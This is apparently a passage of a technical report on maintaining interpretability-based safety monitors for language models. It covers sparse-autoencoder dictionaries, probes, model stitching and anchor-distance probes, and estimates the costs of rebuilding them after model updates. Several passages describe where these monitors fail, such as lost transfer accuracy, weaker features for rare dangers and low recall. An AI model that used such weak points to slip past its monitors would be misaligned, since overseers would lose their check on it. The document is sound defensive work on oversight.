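Published collections take much more compute because they cover many layers, widths and levels of sparsity. Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Training them used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and Google DeepMind (2024) also puts it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, so the collection took at least $6 \times 10^{22}$, roughly 1,600 times the estimate of $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ for one layer. That averages about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per dictionary, which is close to the one-layer estimate.

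The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters. That collection includes more complicated tools that read several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues say a comprehensive collection is still expensive compared with probing.

*Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models but doesn't report how much compute the training took. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, has the same activation size as the example above, and its dictionaries are about as wide. It has 72 dictionaries, one for each of its 36 layers at each of two sparsity levels. Training them on 2 billion tokens each would take about 14 days on one H100. Training them in 72 separate jobs would take much longer, because a single pass through the model can supply activations for every layer.

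Smaller teams have to be more selective about which layers they cover. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs to train dictionaries for three Qwen3 chat models. They covered every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but only nine early layers of the 8B model.

A monitor needs a dictionary for only one layer, so its owner doesn't have to pay for a collection like these. A public dictionary that fits the model can reduce the cost to almost nothing. However, six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, so someone monitoring a chat model would often be using a dictionary trained on a base model's activations.

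### Names

Researchers usually name features automatically, by giving a capable language model passages on which a feature fires strongly and prompting it to describe what the passages have in common. If this takes 2,000 tokens per feature, naming all 65,536 features takes about 130 million tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations to process those tokens, which would take about 13 hours at the speed assumed above.

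Most of those names are unnecessary for a monitor. Naming the 1,000 features in a monitor like Tillman and Mossing's would take only 12 minutes. But automatic descriptions can be wrong, as with the Italian-places feature labelled as names of researchers, so someone should check the ones that operators will rely on. At two minutes per feature, a person would need 33 hours to check 1,000 features, which is longer than it takes to train the dictionary on the GPU. A monitor with 20 features would take 40 minutes to check, but losing any one of them would affect it more.

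### Retraining a probe instead

A plain probe needs no dictionary and no names. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled prompts with an average of 200 tokens. Running them through the same 8B model takes

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 200{,}000 = 3.2 \times 10^{15}$$

operations, or about eight seconds on the H100. Fitting a logistic regression to the activations takes little more. The new dictionary needs about 12,000 times as much compute, and its monitor needs the same kind of labelled examples afterwards.

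The difference in compute at run time is smaller. A monitor that reads 1,000 features with fixed thresholds performs about 8 million operations per token, or 0.05% of what the language model performs. A TopK dictionary has to compute all 65,536 features to find the largest ones, which raises the share to about 3%.

If a team cares only about accuracy, the resources needed to carry over or rebuild a monitor favour the probe even more strongly than the accuracy comparisons did. A team that also wants readable alarms has reason to look for a way to keep its old dictionary.

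### Fine-tuning the old dictionary

The researchers who swapped dictionaries between base and chat models in 2024 also adapted the dictionary for the base version of Mistral-7B by training it further on 5 million tokens of the chat version's activations. The adapted dictionary reconstructed chat activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer active features on average. It also handled the activations of extreme norm that the original dictionary had reconstructed very badly.

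In the 8B example, fine-tuning on 5 million tokens would take about four minutes. Google has used the same approach on a large scale. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat-model dictionary from the matching base-model dictionary and fine-tuned it on the chat model's answers to public sets of user prompts. They report that this made training converge faster and allowed direct comparison between the two dictionaries.

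Both cases are warm starts. The 2024 experiment measured only reconstruction and sparsity, not whether features kept their meaning or whether a monitor still worked. The researchers also fine-tuned and tested the dictionary on general web text, not conversations. Even if a dictionary is perfectly adapted, the monitor's features may need to be selected again, as with the refusal features in Gemma 2 2B.

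Fine-tuning the old dictionary is also unlikely to help much when the two models differ greatly. The researchers tried it only on Mistral, where the old dictionary already worked well on most tokens, and not on the first-generation Gemma, where it had failed. In a newly pretrained model, the old dictionary's directions have no particular meaning, so fine-tuning would offer little advantage over starting again.

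### Mapping the dictionary to another model

When two models represent similar concepts in different directions, a team can try to translate the dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used an affine stitch, which is a pair of mappings between the models' activations, each made of a matrix and an offset. One mapping takes an activation $x$ from the new model and approximates the old model's activation as $Ax + a$. The other translates an old activation $y$ back as $By + b$. Chen and colleagues trained both mappings on unlabelled text, with an extra penalty if translating there and back changed the activation.

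The old SAE can then read $Ax + a$, and the second mapping can translate its reconstruction back. All these translations are affine, so they fold into the SAE's own weights:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}A, \qquad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}a + b_{enc},$$

$$W'_{dec} = BW_{dec}, \qquad b'_{dec} = Bb_{dec} + b.$$

The result is an ordinary dictionary for the new model, with every feature in its old position. For a monitor that uses only the encoder, this is Duan's realignment with an added offset. It is folded into the encoder, so it adds no computation when the monitor runs.

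Chen and colleagues tested the method between small and large models of the same family, not between successive versions of one model. Without further training, the translated dictionaries reconstructed activations poorly. The unexplained share of the variation rose from 11% in GPT-2 small to 39% in GPT-2 medium, from 17% to 52% between two Pythia models, and from 21% to 42% between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This is partly because the smaller model has fewer dimensions, and a translated dictionary can detect and rebuild only what lies in a subspace of that size. An update that leaves the activation size unchanged would avoid this limit.

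The translated dictionaries were more useful as starting points for training. On Pythia-160M, training from one reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than training from random weights, including the compute for the stitch. The researchers estimated that the stitch takes about 1% of the compute of a full SAE run. By the formula used above, their figure for the SAE run should be ten times larger, which would make the stitch's share even smaller.

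These savings leave out the language models' forward passes, because Chen and colleagues assumed the activations were already on disk. In the 8B example, suppose a good starting point halves the number of tokens needed and the stitch takes 200 million tokens, as theirs did. Even though the old model must also process those 200 million tokens, the total falls from about 27 hours to 16.

They also came close to testing a portable dictionary monitor. They chose 1 to 50 features on Pythia-70M, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to Pythia-160M through the translated dictionary. Without retraining, the classifier beat one built on random features on most of eight datasets, but it did badly on the datasets for programming languages and human languages. Retraining it on the same features recovered nearly all the accuracy of features chosen from Pythia-160M's own dictionary. A plain probe,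 transferred without retraining, was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160M. The translated dictionary's features were therefore still useful even though it reconstructed only half of the variation, but the classifier had to be retrained to use them well.

On GPT-2, features tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those tied to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Most safety features concern meaning, so a team would have to test each one. Directions that make a model answer in a particular language also worked better after transfer for languages that were common in web text, which suggests that features that detect rare dangers may transfer less well.

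The experiments were limited to models with the same tokenizer and to general web text without special tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect that missing chat-template tokens explain why directions for following instructions transferred poorly. A team should therefore include text in its service's own chat format when fitting the stitch. Features that never fire also tend to stay dead after translation, so part of the new dictionary is wasted from the start.

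### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Another idea is to train a single dictionary on many versions of a model, so that each feature has the same number in all of them. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Read Out*, using 32 pretraining checkpoints of each of four models. Each feature has one direction per checkpoint, so it can rotate, grow or disappear without changing its number. The dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variation in the data, and the one for Pythia-160M did nearly as well on checkpoints left out of training.

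The researchers used weights rather than activations as data. They decomposed the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activation into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and these rows are the data, so building the dictionary requires saved checkpoints but no text. Such a dictionary can show how a model's outputs develop, but it can't detect a harmful request.

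Other researchers have trained crosscoders on activations from several checkpoints, which is closer to what a monitor would need but takes much more compute. Every checkpoint has to process the same text, and the dictionary needs a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint. For 32 versions of the 8B model, the calculation gives about 850 hours on one H100. A live monitor would also have to keep all 32 versions running.

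The training data also doesn't include the next model version, so a team would have to extend the dictionary or retrain it after an update, which could change the features. A better use of the dictionary would be to find which features kept their meaning through past updates and prefer those when choosing features for a new monitor.

### Monitors that measure distances

The probe that Bakker and Louizos built on angles to reference prompts, or anchors, avoids the dictionary altogether. If $g(x)$ is the list of a model's activations on input $x$, joined together across all its layers, the probe's input for anchor $a_j$ is the angle

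$$r_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_j)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_j)\|}\right).$$

With 300 anchors, each input becomes 300 numbers in every model, whatever the size of the model's activations. The monitor is a linear probe on those numbers. To move it to another model, the team runs the anchors through that model once, without labels. For 600 anchors of 200 tokens each, this would take about five seconds in the 8B example.

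Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others from different families. Before each transfer, they chose the source model whose probe worked best on the remaining labelled models. The table compares the carried-over probes with distance-based probes trained on the new model itself:

| Task | AUC, trained on the new model | AUC, carried over | Above-chance AUC kept |
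|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which quiz answer is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Detecting unsafe answers | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Predicting whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The last column treats an AUC of 0.5 as zero. Ordinary probes carried over between two of these models whose activations are the same size detected unsafe answers no better than chance, so the method solves a real problem.

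The safety results were worse on model families outside the original group. For unsafe answers to prompts from the Toxic-chat dataset, carried-over probes had an AUC of 0.876 on OLMo 3 7B, 0.726 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On a mathematics task, the probe carried over to GPT-OSS had an AUC of 0.524, while one trained on that model reached 0.787, so the model contained relevant information that the carried-over probe failed to detect. Transfer to weak models also failed. A probe moved from a 70B to a 1B Llama model performed near chance, although one moved from the 1B to the 70B model did almost as well as a probe trained on the 70B model.

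AUC again understates the loss. In a variant of the safety test where each model judged its own answer, carried-over probes kept an AUC of 0.84 on one dataset, compared with 0.94 for probes trained on the model. Their recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 61%. An operator of a busy service would need a much lower false-positive rate, and the loss could be larger at that rate.

Bakker and Louizos tried several measures of how similarly two models arrange the anchors, but none predicted well whether a particular transfer would succeed. A team can build the monitor for a new model without labels, but it needs labelled examples to test whether the monitor works. With 1,000 labelled examples, the team could also train a new probe in seconds, so transfer is most useful when labels from the new model are scarce.

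After fine-tuning, a smaller update, the researchers' six-layer distance probe was usually at least as accurate with the anchors' old activations as with new ones from the updated model. When they quantized Qwen2.5 3B, the probe lost at most 0.004 of AUC, while ordinary probes lost up to 0.036. This makes it a reasonable backup for a service that fine-tunes one model repeatedly. However, it can't provide the explanations a dictionary monitor does, because it has no features to name.

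### How often the costs recur

The hours needed each year depend on how often the developer changes the model enough to require a rebuild. At four rebuilds a year, the 8B example needs about 107 hours of GPU time and 133 hours of checking features. At one rebuild a month, it needs 320 and 400 hours. Almost any company that runs its own 8B model can afford the computing, but 400 hours of checking is nearly a quarter of a full-time job, and that doesn't include labeling or validation.

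Waiting for someone else's dictionaries can take longer than building one. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and Google DeepMind published the matching dictionaries that December. A service that adopted the model at release would have waited nine months for official dictionaries.

Operators can partly control how often they rebuild a monitor. A monitor that reads a separate small model, as Rakuten's does, rarely needs rebuilding. If the monitor has to read the main model, operators can at least keep the same dictionary as long as the model doesn't change and the monitor still works.

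### A maintenance routine

The team has to prepare before an update, while the old model is still available. It should keep a fixed test set of harmful and harmless requests, with extra examples of rare dangers, and record the monitor's score and each chosen feature's raw output for every request. It should also save some of the old model's activations on unlabelled text, because realignment and stitching need them. Five million activations from the 8B model take up about 82 gigabytes, far less than the full training data.

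How much to do after an update depends on the kind of change:

| Update | Response |
|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 bits | Check accuracy and the false-positive rate |
| Stronger quantization, or pruning | Check each chosen feature too; reset thresholds or replace damaged features |
| New prompt template | Test old and new templates on both versions; keep the old layout for the monitor if possible |
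| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Run the full test and expect to repair |
| Base model to chat model | Fine-tune the dictionary and choose features again |
| Newly pretrained model | Rebuild |

The check should use the old threshold, since that is what the service would be running. If the monitor fails, the team can try the cheapest repairs first. The times below are for the 8B model, with requests of 200 tokens:

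| Repair | Examples needed | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Set a new threshold | 10,000 harmless requests | 80 seconds |
| Refit the weights, or choose new features from the old dictionary | 1,000 labelled requests | 8 seconds |
| Realign the new activations with the old ones | 10,000 unlabelled requests, run through both versions | Under 3 minutes |
| Fine-tune the dictionary | 5 million tokens of unlabelled text, then labelled requests | 4 minutes |
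| Train a new dictionary | 2 billion tokens of unlabelled text, then labelled requests | 27 hours |

After each repair, the team should rerun the full test, including the rare dangers, and stop making repairs once the monitor passes. If it repeatedly tunes the monitor to the same test set, the results will overstate its performance, so the team should hold back some labelled requests for a final check. If the team fine-tunes the dictionary, it should also recheck the descriptions of the chosen features, even if accuracy has recovered.

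Forecasting which monitors are likely to fail can help a team with dozens of them decide where to start. Monitors that depend on one or two features, read a late layer or detect something rare should be among the first.

When a service moves to a newly pretrained model, it can be without a working dictionary monitor for days. Meanwhile, the team can train a plain probe on its existing labelled prompts, validate it and deploy it the same day. If the rebuilt dictionary monitor is less accurate than the probe, the probe can continue to raise alarms, and operators can use the dictionary to examine the cases the probe flags.
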